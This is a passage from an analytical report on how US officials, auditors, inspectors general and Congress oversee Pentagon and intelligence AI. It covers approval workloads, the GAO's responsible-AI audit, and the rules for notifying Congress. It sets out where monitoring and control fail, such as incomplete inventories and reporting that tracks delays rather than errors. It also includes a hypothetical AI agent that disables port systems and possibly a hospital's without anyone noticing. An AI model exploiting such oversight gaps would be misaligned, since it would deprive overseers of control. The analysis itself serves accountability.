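The heaviest workload is 150 times the lightest, even though the agency runs the same AI in every row. One official could not feasibly review every output. At the ten minutes assumed for each of May's warrants, one person would need 57 hours to review the targets that American forces struck in Iran in a single day with Maven's help, which averaged about 340.

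An official who reviews whole projects may miss the riskiest use of AI within one. A model that began by summarising reports may now also suggest targets, while the project keeps its name and budget line. Reviewing each use would catch this, but would take up most of the official's week. Reviewing each model update makes sense when models change quickly, as they do under Hegseth's order to supply new ones within 30 days of release. Much of that work is repetitive, though, and if 40 projects share a model, one good test of the new version could serve many of them.

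Sorting projects into categories of risk saves the most time, and people who want limits set before a system is used rely on these categories. An agency head can decide once that no model may suggest targets without a second source, and then leave decisions about translation tools to others. But someone has to sort the 300 projects, and that person largely determines which ones the agency head sees. A project manager who wants quick approval has a reason to describe a targeting tool as an aid to analysis.

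British governments have already changed the unit they count. Until 1998, any change to an interception warrant, such as adding a new telephone number, required a new warrant. After that, officials recorded these "modifications" separately. Bunyan (2015), who has compiled the figures since 1977, counts 1,973 new warrants and 3,367 modifications in 2004. A count of new warrants alone would have covered little more than a third of the decisions. The change may still have been sensible, because a suspect's new telephone number seldom raises a new question of principle, and senior officials could sign many modifications without the minister.

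The number of decisions is also a poor measure of how many people they affect. In 2024 there were 27 bulk interception warrants alongside the 3,058 targeted ones. A bulk warrant lets an agency collect the communications that pass through a system, such as an undersea cable, without naming each person whose messages it may collect. A minister could spend a whole working day on each of the 27 and still have most of the year left. Many AI approvals resemble bulk warrants because one signature may let a model process everything an agency collects. These approvals deserve much more than ten minutes, and there may be few enough of them for a senior official to spend that long on each.

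A small staff could do the preparation. If they spent ten hours on each of the 600 project reviews, they would need 6,000 hours a year, the work of about four people, whom an agency with 300 AI projects can afford to employ. But they would have to start from a complete list of projects, and NSM-25, which required an inventory of the riskier uses, is no longer in force.

### When approvals outgrew their leaders

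American presidents have repeatedly had to decide how many lethal strikes to approve personally. According to press reports from Barack Obama's first term, he approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskiest ones in Pakistan, about a third of the total. In 2013 he issued written rules for strikes outside war zones, which required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Under these rules, senior officials from several agencies reviewed each proposed target, and Obama decided when they disagreed or when the target was American.

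In January 2015 an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA had not known they were there. The White House later said that the operation had followed Obama's rules but that he had not specifically approved it. He apologised publicly and took full responsibility for a strike he had supervised only by setting the rules.

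President Trump loosened this system in 2017. He exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's rules, then replaced the rules with a plan for each country. Under these plans, commanders could act without senior officials in Washington reviewing each strike. Trump's officials wanted faster decisions and less interference from the White House. Strikes in both countries rose sharply that year. They then fell in Yemen, from about 130 in 2017 to 36 in 2018, but rose in Somalia, from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019, so the course of the fighting evidently mattered as well as the approval process.

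President Biden brought most of these decisions back to the White House in 2021, and from 2022 his rules required the president's approval before a person could become a target, with exceptions such as self-defence. Trump relaxed the rules again in 2025, according to press reports. It is hard to tell whether central review prevented mistakes, because Trump had earlier changed who could be a target and who approved strikes at the same time. A simple comparison of civilian deaths would mix the effects of the two changes, and no administration appears to have published a better comparison.

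Approval of offensive cyber operations has followed a similar course. A directive that Obama signed in 2012 required the president's approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage. Military officers complained that objections from other agencies could hold up an operation for months. In 2018 Trump changed the rules so that the president could delegate approval of defined types of operation to the secretary of defense. Cyber Command reportedly cut off a Russian propaganda company's internet connection during that year's congressional elections. Its commander later told the Senate that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election.

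Biden kept most of this delegation but reportedly gave the White House and the State Department more notice of operations. Notice takes less of leaders' time than approval and still lets them object. It might also suit AI deployments that are risky enough for a minister to know about but too numerous to approve one by one.

Public information about delegation mainly covers speed and the number of operations, partly because of secrecy: the government rarely discloses its failed cyber operations. The missing information matters more for AI. A general authorized to strike a particular group has a fairly definite task, while an official authorized to approve AI tools may find a year later that people are using them for work nobody had mentioned.

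### What reaches the top

Hegseth has also delegated decisions about drones. In July 2025 he moved authority to buy and operate them "from the bureaucracy to our warfighters", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Secretary Pete Hegseth’s memo seeks to bolster U.S. military drone dominance*. That December he gave local commanders more discretion to act against drones over military sites in the United States. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* says one memo replaced about ten older ones (C-UAS stands for counter-unmanned aircraft systems, or defences against drones).

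In January 2026 Hegseth himself approved lending a Pentagon laser to border officers, but that did not prevent a mistake in how they used it. The Cipher Brief reports that in February, at Fort Bliss, Texas, the officers fired it at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. Aviation officials then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 specifies more precisely what reaches senior officials. Requests left unanswered for a month go to his front office. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's defences against drones. Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November. The corrected version requires officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in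 *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

The Pentagon has made approvals easier. Its release, reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data where relevant, and give interim or time-limited approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Lawyers should generally review a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

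Neither the release nor the press accounts of the memo mention a duty to explain an approval to the task force, or to tell Hegseth's office if an approved system later fails. Approvals do leave some records. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will keep hazard assessments and approved safety measures. Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct a bad decision, but keeping them would not bring the decision to the secretary's attention.

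An official with doubts about a system therefore has a reason to approve it. Refusing requires a written explanation, which a task force eager for speed will read, and waiting too long leads to a complaint to the secretary's office. This pressure has a serious argument behind it, because a base that waits months for permission to use a working defence is also in danger. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The memo asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and it doesn't change the rules on when they may act against a drone. But the reports that go to senior officials under the memo mostly concern delay.

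Another agency may supply some of the missing information. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) describes a November agreement between the Pentagon and four other departments. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems, provide any data that show unsafe conditions and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. The FAA does not answer to Hegseth, so it has less reason to treat every delay as a failure. The departments have not published the agreement. Its safety assessments concern danger to aircraft, so they would not cover most uses of AI.

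Counter-drone weapons are also easier to supervise by exception than most AI, because their failures tend to be visible. A laser fired at balloons can close the airspace around a city. If a language model mistranslates an intercepted message, the analyst may never find out, in which case no one can report it. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer is also responsible for creating a faster approval process for counter-drone systems. If that office applied the memo's reporting rules to AI software, Hegseth would learn which tools were delayed but very little about which tools made errors.

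Random checks would correct much of this and take little of the secretary's time. Suppose, again as an illustration, that officials approve 930 requests in a year and that 30 of the approved systems have a serious fault. If the secretary's staff picked 47 approvals at random, about one in 20, they would have nearly a four-in-five chance of picking at least one faulty system. At ten minutes each, the secretary could read all 47 files in less than eight hours a year. Recognising the fault would take longer and require someone who understood the system, but subordinates could not keep a selected file from the secretary by treating the approval as routine.

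## What inspectors general and auditors have found

Auditors have found that the Pentagon's list of AI is probably incomplete and that seven of the ten posts in its responsible-AI office were empty. A secretary of defense who wanted random checks on AI would need a complete list to draw from and staff who could recognise a fault in a file.

### A survey of ten projects

The most detailed public evidence comes from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A Senate report on the 2025 defence bill called for a GAO review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. In May 2021 a deputy secretary's memo set out six tenets for Responsible AI: governance, the trust of troops, a product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation and the workforce. In 2022 the Pentagon turned these into a plan with 64 "lines of effort". Its chief digital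 and AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and agencies carry it out.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered only a small share of them.

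Nine of the ten had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Six project officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by NPR. The other four had not identified any, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Those four teams may have very simple systems, or they may not have looked hard for risks.

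Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets. Testers judge a finished system against its requirements, so if those omit, say, an operator's ability to recognise a wrong answer, the system can pass every test without anyone checking for it. But a mismatch with the tenets did not break a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage.

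Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. The Pentagon had put these officials forward to answer for the project. If three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor the system, an official several levels above them is unlikely to know either.

GAO did not draw the ten projects at random from the 378, and it warned that the results do not generalise to the department. Even if it had, three "don't knows" out of ten would have been compatible with anything from about 7 to 65% of all the projects, or roughly 25 to 250 of them. The survey therefore shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are. It also relies on officials' own accounts, but they had little reason to exaggerate the gaps because they knew that Congress's auditor would read their answers.

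The survey included intelligence agencies and touched on classified work. The Marine Corps answered that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools, which help teams identify and track a project's risks, were not available in the classified environment. Outsiders have the least chance of catching mistakes there. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. Deeks had predicted similar problems from secrecy and opaque software.

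But the survey closed in August 2025, more than eight months before the classified-network agreements of May 2026, and GAO updated its summaries of the ten projects only to March 2026. The audit is therefore good evidence about oversight before the new models arrived, but it provides almost no evidence about how well anyone supervises them now.

### Three people for ten posts

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, for the Responsible AI Division in the chief digital and AI office. The division had filled three of the ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still unfinished by April, according to Military Times. Officials told GAO that the staff shortage had kept them from taking further steps they had already identified. They also thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

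The services and agencies are supposed to check their own AI projects, using methods and expertise supplied by the division. Officials told GAO that more access to such expertise would help them. The division's three people cannot check all 378 uses of AI themselves. If they did nothing else, and each worked 1,800 hours a year, they would have about 14 hours for each use. Other parts of the Pentagon may employ people who do similar work under another title, and the count of three would not include them.

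The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Working Council, in which people from across the department compare methods and settle shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Both projects were sensible, but the council is very fragile if it stops meeting whenever about three people are busy. The gap began before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his administration's preference for speed cannot fully explain it.

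Four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they ran into problems the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, who were building their own oversight structure, struggled to find out what others had done. None of these problems was a known accident, and GAO did not try to show that the gap had caused one.

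Hegseth would probably see these facts differently. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he called it "unacceptable" that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles took months and years. Some committees deserve that criticism, but this council shared advice and did not approve projects, so its absence did not prevent any delays. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, because both depend on testing and on users who know a system's limits.

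GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council that sets out roles and a meeting schedule, and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. It gave no public date for either, and a GAO representative told NPR on 22 October that the Pentagon had not yet made the changes.

### An unfinished list

In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general audited the protection of AI data and told the department's AI centre to find a way to account for AI projects accurately. By April 2021 officials had counted 685 AI projects. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the inventory left out classified activities and that the Pentagon had no overall plan for completing it. Officials said later phases of the inventory would fill the gaps.

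The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations GAO made in 2022. It later produced a roadmap for the inventory, after the White House budget office asked how the Pentagon would track spending on AI, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented. The closure does not show that the Pentagon has a complete inventory, because GAO had asked only for a plan to make one.

At least one list now includes classified activities. To find contracts to study for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO auditors reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Pentagon. GAO noted that the department, unlike most of the executive branch, does not have to maintain or publish an inventory of its AI uses, though it was taking steps to track them. The AI office then put the total at 378 for February 2026, while still seeking more information. Its officials said the true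 total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes.

The three figures do not show how the number of Pentagon AI projects changed after 2021, because only the first, 685, counts "projects". The other two count "activities" and "use cases", and one project can contain many uses. It is also unclear whether any of the lists includes AI inside special access programmes. The Pentagon therefore has partial inventories but no publicly known complete one. If a secretary drew a random sample from the list of 378, it would exclude any unreported system, and programme managers who want to avoid questions have a reason not to report theirs.

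The same audit found that the Pentagon does not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, because its policies do not require it. If one office discovers that its contract gives it no right to test a model after an update, for example, it may negotiate a better contract next time, but another office could still sign the old one. GAO recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies start collecting these lessons, and all four agreed.

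### How an inspector general gets in

An inspector general has a legal right to the agency's records, so in principle a programme manager cannot withhold test results just because they are embarrassing. The Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena documents from companies and testimony from people outside the government. This matters for AI because the supplier's engineers may know more about a model's faults than any service member.

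To examine a special access programme, inspectors need clearances and a place on its access list, and they must first know that it exists. The Pentagon has separate internal overseers for intelligence work, and an April 2017 directive gave their senior official "complete and unrestricted access" to information about that work, including special access programmes. Agency heads had to give overseers access to any employee, and officials had to report questionable activities up the chain every quarter. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD* (2017) welcomed these rules but added that it was unclear from a distance how well the system worked.

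The secretary of defense, the CIA director and the director of national intelligence can each stop their inspector general from starting or completing an inquiry.

| Inspector general | Who can stop an inquiry | On what grounds | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Secretary of defense | National security, where the inquiry needs information on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counter-intelligence or similar matters | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
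| CIA | CIA director | Vital national security interests | The director's reasons within seven days |
| Intelligence community | Director of national intelligence | Vital national security interests | The director's reasons within seven days |

These grounds would cover much of the AI on classified networks, since a targeting system uses operational plans and a translation system uses intelligence. But Congress must be notified of a formal block, so a department that wants to keep inspectors away from a programme would attract less attention by delaying their access or never mentioning the programme.

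An inspector general's findings normally go to the officials concerned and then to the head of the agency, and Congress receives a summary twice a year. If a problem is particularly serious, the inspector general can report it at once to the agency head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Under this procedure, even a busy secretary would learn of a dangerous fault within a week, provided that inspectors had found it.

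The public may see very little of what an inspector general finds. In February 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) listed an evaluation of how American forces in the Indo-Pacific share intelligence with partners, but noted that the report was classified and that no redacted version was available. Such a report can still be useful because the commander and the committees can read it.

### What inspectors have reviewed

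The Defense Department inspector general's public work on AI has mainly concerned management. A 2022 evaluation of Maven, for instance, examined how the Pentagon monitored the project's contracts. Two years later, inspectors set out to evaluate both the Pentagon AI office's policies and how the office buys and develops AI. They dropped the review of buying and development because the policies were so far behind schedule, according to the inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024).

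The deputy secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive defining the AI office's role, but it was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed a shortage of staff to publish policies and the amount of coordination needed across the department. People in the AI office and the chief information officer's office told the inspectors that the delay had caused confusion over who was responsible for what. The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it had finished a separate overdue plan by the time the evaluation came out that November. It issued the directive the same month. The evaluation may have sped up the directive, since the inspectors noted that officials had increased their efforts after the evaluation began.

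Inspectors had reason to spend months on an overdue directive, because accountability through the chain of command depends on knowing who was supposed to act. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said that the Pentagon had enough senior people but often lacked clarity about which of them was responsible.

Another audit found that the AI office had failed to put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana, its main data platform, and the 437 Pentagon systems it draws on, according to MeriTalk. If data arrives incomplete or altered, an AI tool that relies on such a platform can give a wrong answer even when the model works correctly.

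The reviews most relevant to secret intelligence are harder to assess. In August 2023 the inspector general completed a classified evaluation of how the Pentagon's intelligence agencies use human language technology, which includes software for transcribing and translating speech and text. In June 2026 the same office began checking on AI recommendations that had not yet been carried out, including those from the language evaluation (DoW Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*). The public does not know whether the inspectors measured how often the software mistranslated, or what the agencies changed.

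In 2019 the inspector general of the intelligence community, who covers the work of the director of national intelligence, warned that agencies were investing far more in using AI than in overseeing it, and that this imbalance could leave nobody properly accountable. No public survey of the intelligence agencies comparable to GAO's appears to have followed.

These reviews have focused much more on policies, staff, contracts and data than on whether deployed models give correct answers, partly for practical reasons. Inspectors can check whether a policy met its deadline without knowing anything about neural networks, but to measure a model's errors they need a set of cases in which someone has established the correct answer. Establishing it is tedious for a translated phone call and may be impossible for a target that no longer exists.

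### Dismissals since January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, who had earlier held the same post at the NSA. The White House's emails cited "changing priorities", and Trump said that such removals were common practice. Ronald Reagan also removed the inspectors general he inherited in 1981 and later rehired some of them. But Congress has since required presidents to give it 30 days' notice and, from 2022, detailed reasons specific to each case.

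Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, eight months after Storch's removal, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had plainly broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could then give notice and remove them again 30 days later. The ruling confirms that the notice rule binds the president, but it also shows that the rule does little to protect an inspector general.

In a speech to generals and admirals that month, Hegseth said complainers had "weaponized" the inspector general process, and he promised quicker decisions and an end to anonymous complaints. Commanders who spend a year under investigation over a baseless accusation have good reason to want these changes, but a junior analyst may be unwilling to report how colleagues use AI if the complaint must be signed.

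In December 2025, the Pentagon inspector general's office, under an acting head, reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by using Signal, a commercial messaging app, on his own phone to send details of planned strikes in Yemen, and that this had created a risk to the operation. Hegseth had refused an interview and sent a written statement instead. The report is good evidence that the office could still criticise the secretary after the dismissals. But the investigation was unusually easy to start, because a journalist whom officials had added to the chat by mistake had published the messages, and senior senators from both parties had asked for an inquiry. Mistakes made by a secret AI deployment would not become public in this way.

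### Fewer testers and a new place for the AI office

Inspectors and auditors often rely on tests supervised by others, and the Pentagon has cut the office that supervises the most independent ones, that of the director of operational test and evaluation. Congress created the director's post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director oversees realistic trials of major systems and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has issued that report. In late 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

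In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster. The services still conduct their own tests, but the cut left fewer people to notice when a test was too easy. The office also concentrates on major weapons programmes, so even when fully staffed it may never have reviewed an AI model that an agency bought as a cloud service.

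The cut was part of a wider reduction. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects on readiness. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 required agencies to test all their AI systems. This will be difficult with fewer testers unless much of the work can be automated.

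The AI office has also moved further from the secretary. Its head reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but the office now comes under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Officials argued that responsibility for innovation had become fragmented, with overlapping roles and unclear authority. Andrew Mapes of the AI office told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move sent "strong signals" that AI was a priority.

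Both arguments have some merit, since inspectors had found the same confusion over roles. But the office that promotes responsible AI now answers to the official responsible for speeding up AI adoption, and a warning from the three people in its Responsible AI Division must pass through one more level before it reaches Hegseth. The January 2026 strategy also changed what the division is supposed to promote. According to GAO, it "clarified" that responsible AI means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A restriction like Anthropic's would therefore count against a model under the department's responsible AI policy.

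GAO is harder for a president to influence than an inspector general is. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. But GAO has less access to the intelligence agencies, which generally keep it away from their core operations and deal with the intelligence committees instead. It also cannot order the Pentagon to act. In October 2026 it therefore asked Congress to consider making the department carry out two older recommendations, one to define who does what when its organisations work together on AI and the other to set a deadline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon accepted the first recommendation in March 2022, and its officials now expect to finish carrying it out by April 2027.

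## What legislatures are told and can check

Members of Congress can press the Pentagon to act on GAO's findings and can question the secretary of defense. But most have little reason to spend time on secret programmes. The main laws requiring the executive to inform them were also written to cover spying, raids and cyber attacks, not AI.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators and their staff look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to sue, and rely on them to find problems.

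Legislators who want to be re-elected should prefer fire alarms. A patrol takes a lot of staff time and mostly turns up conduct that no voter minds, while anyone who raises an alarm already cares about the problem and will be grateful for help. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress had more control over agencies than its few patrols suggested.

Oversight that relies on public complaints works only if people outside the government notice when something goes wrong. A farmer knows when the agriculture department has lost his payment, but people wrongly flagged by a secret model seldom find out, and neither do the groups that might campaign for them. In most fields, think tanks and interest groups help fill gaps in legislators' knowledge, but on intelligence "Congress is on its own", according to the political science site Good Authority. The remaining warnings come mainly from whistleblowers,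 inspectors general, allies and leaks to journalists.

Press reports in the 1970s exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies and persuaded legislators to take a more active role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Congress then began to require regular notice of intelligence activities, under rules that make the executive branch report its own problems.

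### Why intelligence committees attract little effort

The political scientist Amy Zegart interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all thought intelligence oversight was bad and getting worse. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart also counted hearings, including classified ones, and found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 in 2005, compared with 104 at the Foreign Affairs Committee.

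Zegart blames Congress's own incentives as much as executive secrecy. Voters seldom choose a candidate because of intelligence policy, and members can't tell their constituents much about the work. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that a seat on the committee never wins a legislator new roads or bridges for the voters back home. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency, and House rules at the time made members leave the intelligence committee after four terms. Only 5% of the House committee's members had served ten years or more, compared with 32% on House Armed Services.

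Even legislators with access to secret documents might not read them. They have to go to a secure room to do so, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half did. Most of their personal staff lack the clearances to read the documents for them.

The intelligence committees also have limited control over money, because they authorise programmes but the appropriations committees fund them. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to end a secret satellite programme whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators kept funding it. Senator Kit Bond, the intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the appropriators usually dealt with the whole intelligence bill in about 20 minutes.

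Most of these figures are more than 15 years old, and a count of hearings is a crude measure of oversight. Zegart acknowledges that officials sometimes drop a plan because they fear having to defend it to a committee, and nobody can count those plans. But the electoral incentives she describes have probably not changed much. She also argues that full disclosure alone would improve oversight very little, because the value of a briefing depends on the questions members ask.

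The armed services committees should be better at overseeing military AI. Typically a third or more of their members had served in the armed forces, and they stayed on the committees longer. A former officer will know what to ask about a chain of command, though perhaps not about how engineers tested a model.

### Covert action

The strictest duty to inform Congress applies to covert action, which means an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50, requires several steps:

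1. The president signs a "finding" that the action supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may follow the decision by up to 48 hours.
2. The finding names every agency that will take a significant part. It cannot authorise something that has already happened.
3. The president reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins.
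4. The president notifies them in writing of any significant change.

In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report of a finding to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons for the limit, and must tell the other committee members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The president can renew the restriction this way indefinitely.

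The president may also give no prior notice, but must then explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define.

The committees cannot veto an operation they are told about. They can object privately, and Congress can deny funding for the operation, which bars agencies from spending money on it. But a member of the Gang of Eight who wants to cut off the money will find it hard to persuade colleagues who aren't allowed to know about the operation.

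Most intelligence work with AI is not covert action, because the definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. Using a model to translate intercepted calls, for example, requires no finding. The agencies still have a general duty to keep the committees informed of their other activities, including significant failures, but they largely decide for themselves what is significant.

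### Military operations and secret programmes

The definition of covert action also excludes "traditional military activities". The armed forces can therefore conduct operations that closely resemble covert action but fall under Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that governs the military, and follow different rules for informing Congress, according to another Congressional Research Service paper. In 2018 Congress defined secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities in the code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. These operations therefore need no presidential finding, and the Pentagon reports them to the defence committees.

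Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to give these committees written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive" cyber operation. The two main conditions are that the operation targets a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities, and that it carries at least a medium risk in some respect, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. The secretary can also decide to report an operation that does not meet the risk condition. Pentagon staff estimate these risks, and the secretary writes the procedures for giving notice.

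Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code separately requires the Defense Department to notify Congress within 48 hours whenever the armed forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon, with no exception for acknowledged wars. It also requires quarterly reports on legal reviews of cyber weapons, but only of their aggregate results.

Pentagon officials must also brief the defence committees every quarter on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. The U.S. Code requires them to bring a classified "placemat" (a one-page summary) and an unclassified memorandum.

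The Pentagon may not start a special access programme until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice of it, according to section 119 of the U.S. Code. The usual reports on these programmes cover purpose, milestones and cost. Details that the secretary withholds from them go only to the chairs and senior minority members of four committees and two subcommittees, at most 12 people. A note in the code lists the annual reports for termination at the end of 2021, though the Pentagon may still send them. Adding an AI model to an existing programme doesn't start a new one, so it would not by itself require another 30-day notice.

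| Activity | Notice normally goes to | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Before it starts |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| All offensive military cyber operations | Defence committees | Quarterly briefing |
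| New special access programme | Defence committees | At least 30 days before it starts |

The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016) also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of such operations, which are mainly attempts to kill or capture particular people. None of these duties depends on whether the operation uses AI. Using a model to rank buildings for air strikes in an acknowledged war would generally trigger none of them.

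### One cyber operation by two routes

Suppose the United States wants to stop a foreign port from shipping missiles to a militia. An AI agent will enter the port's computers, find the ones that control the cranes and disable them, without asking a person to approve each one. The two countries are not at war, and the US government wants to hide its role.

If the CIA uses an AI agent in a covert action, the president signs a finding, and the intelligence committees, or at least the Gang of Eight, read it before the agent starts. The finding names the CIA but need not name the company that built the model, because the duty to disclose outside participants does not cover government contractors. It also need not give the model's error rate. A member who thinks to ask for test results can do so through the committee, which has a right to request any material the government holds on the operation.

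In the second month, the CIA replaces the model with a newer one that is faster but makes different mistakes. The president must report a "significant change". In judging whether something is a significant new undertaking, the president must consider factors including the risk to life and whether it needs wider authority. A new model might qualify, but a CIA lawyer could reasonably call the replacement routine maintenance.

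If Cyber Command runs the same operation under Title 10, nobody in Congress has to be told beforehand. The agent may do nothing but map the port's network for weeks. Ali argued in *The Bloody Nose* (2019) that section 395 would not affect the oversight of some such preparatory operations. Congress has since amended the section, but it still covers only operations intended to have a cyber effect, so Congress may first learn of the mapping in a quarterly briefing.

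After the agent stops the cranes, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours that it has used a cyber weapon, if lawyers had approved the agent as one. It must also report a sensitive operation if it rated any of the listed risks as medium or high. The phrase "following such operation" suggests that the deadline for this second report runs from the end of the operation. That date could be unclear if an agent keeps working for three months, but is rarely in doubt for a raid that lasts an hour.

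The intelligence committees may be able to object before the CIA's AI agent acts, while the defence committees would probably learn of Cyber Command's agent only afterwards. Neither route guarantees that anyone will find out if the agent also disabled a hospital's computers because they looked like the port's, since someone in the operation would have to detect the error first.

### What lawmakers knew about AI in the Iran war

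NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used on Iran* reported in March 2026 that legislators responsible for the Pentagon knew little about its use of AI in the Iran war. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked a detailed enough view to know whether a person always took part in approving strikes. "My plate is full already," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that."

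Rogers behaved much as McCubbins and Schwartz would have predicted. The chair of a committee that covers the whole defence budget in wartime can't study every targeting tool and may reasonably leave that to others. But whether a person approves each strike is an important question, and a chair has more power than other members to get it answered.

Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, also thought Congress knew too little about AI on the battlefield. He said he would press for classified briefings from senior officials. At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly, a Democrat, told defence officials that Congress had no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations. He wanted answers before the Pentagon fielded many more such systems.

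Rob Wittman, a Republican on Rogers's committee, spoke confidently about what Rogers said he lacked information on. "There's never a situation where a human's not in the loop," he told NOTUS, referring to decisions to use a weapon. Wittman may have had a better briefing, but he cited no evidence. He may also have meant less than his words suggest. American warships have long carried guns that, in automatic mode, fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. A sailor decides to turn that mode on, so one could say a human is in the loop.

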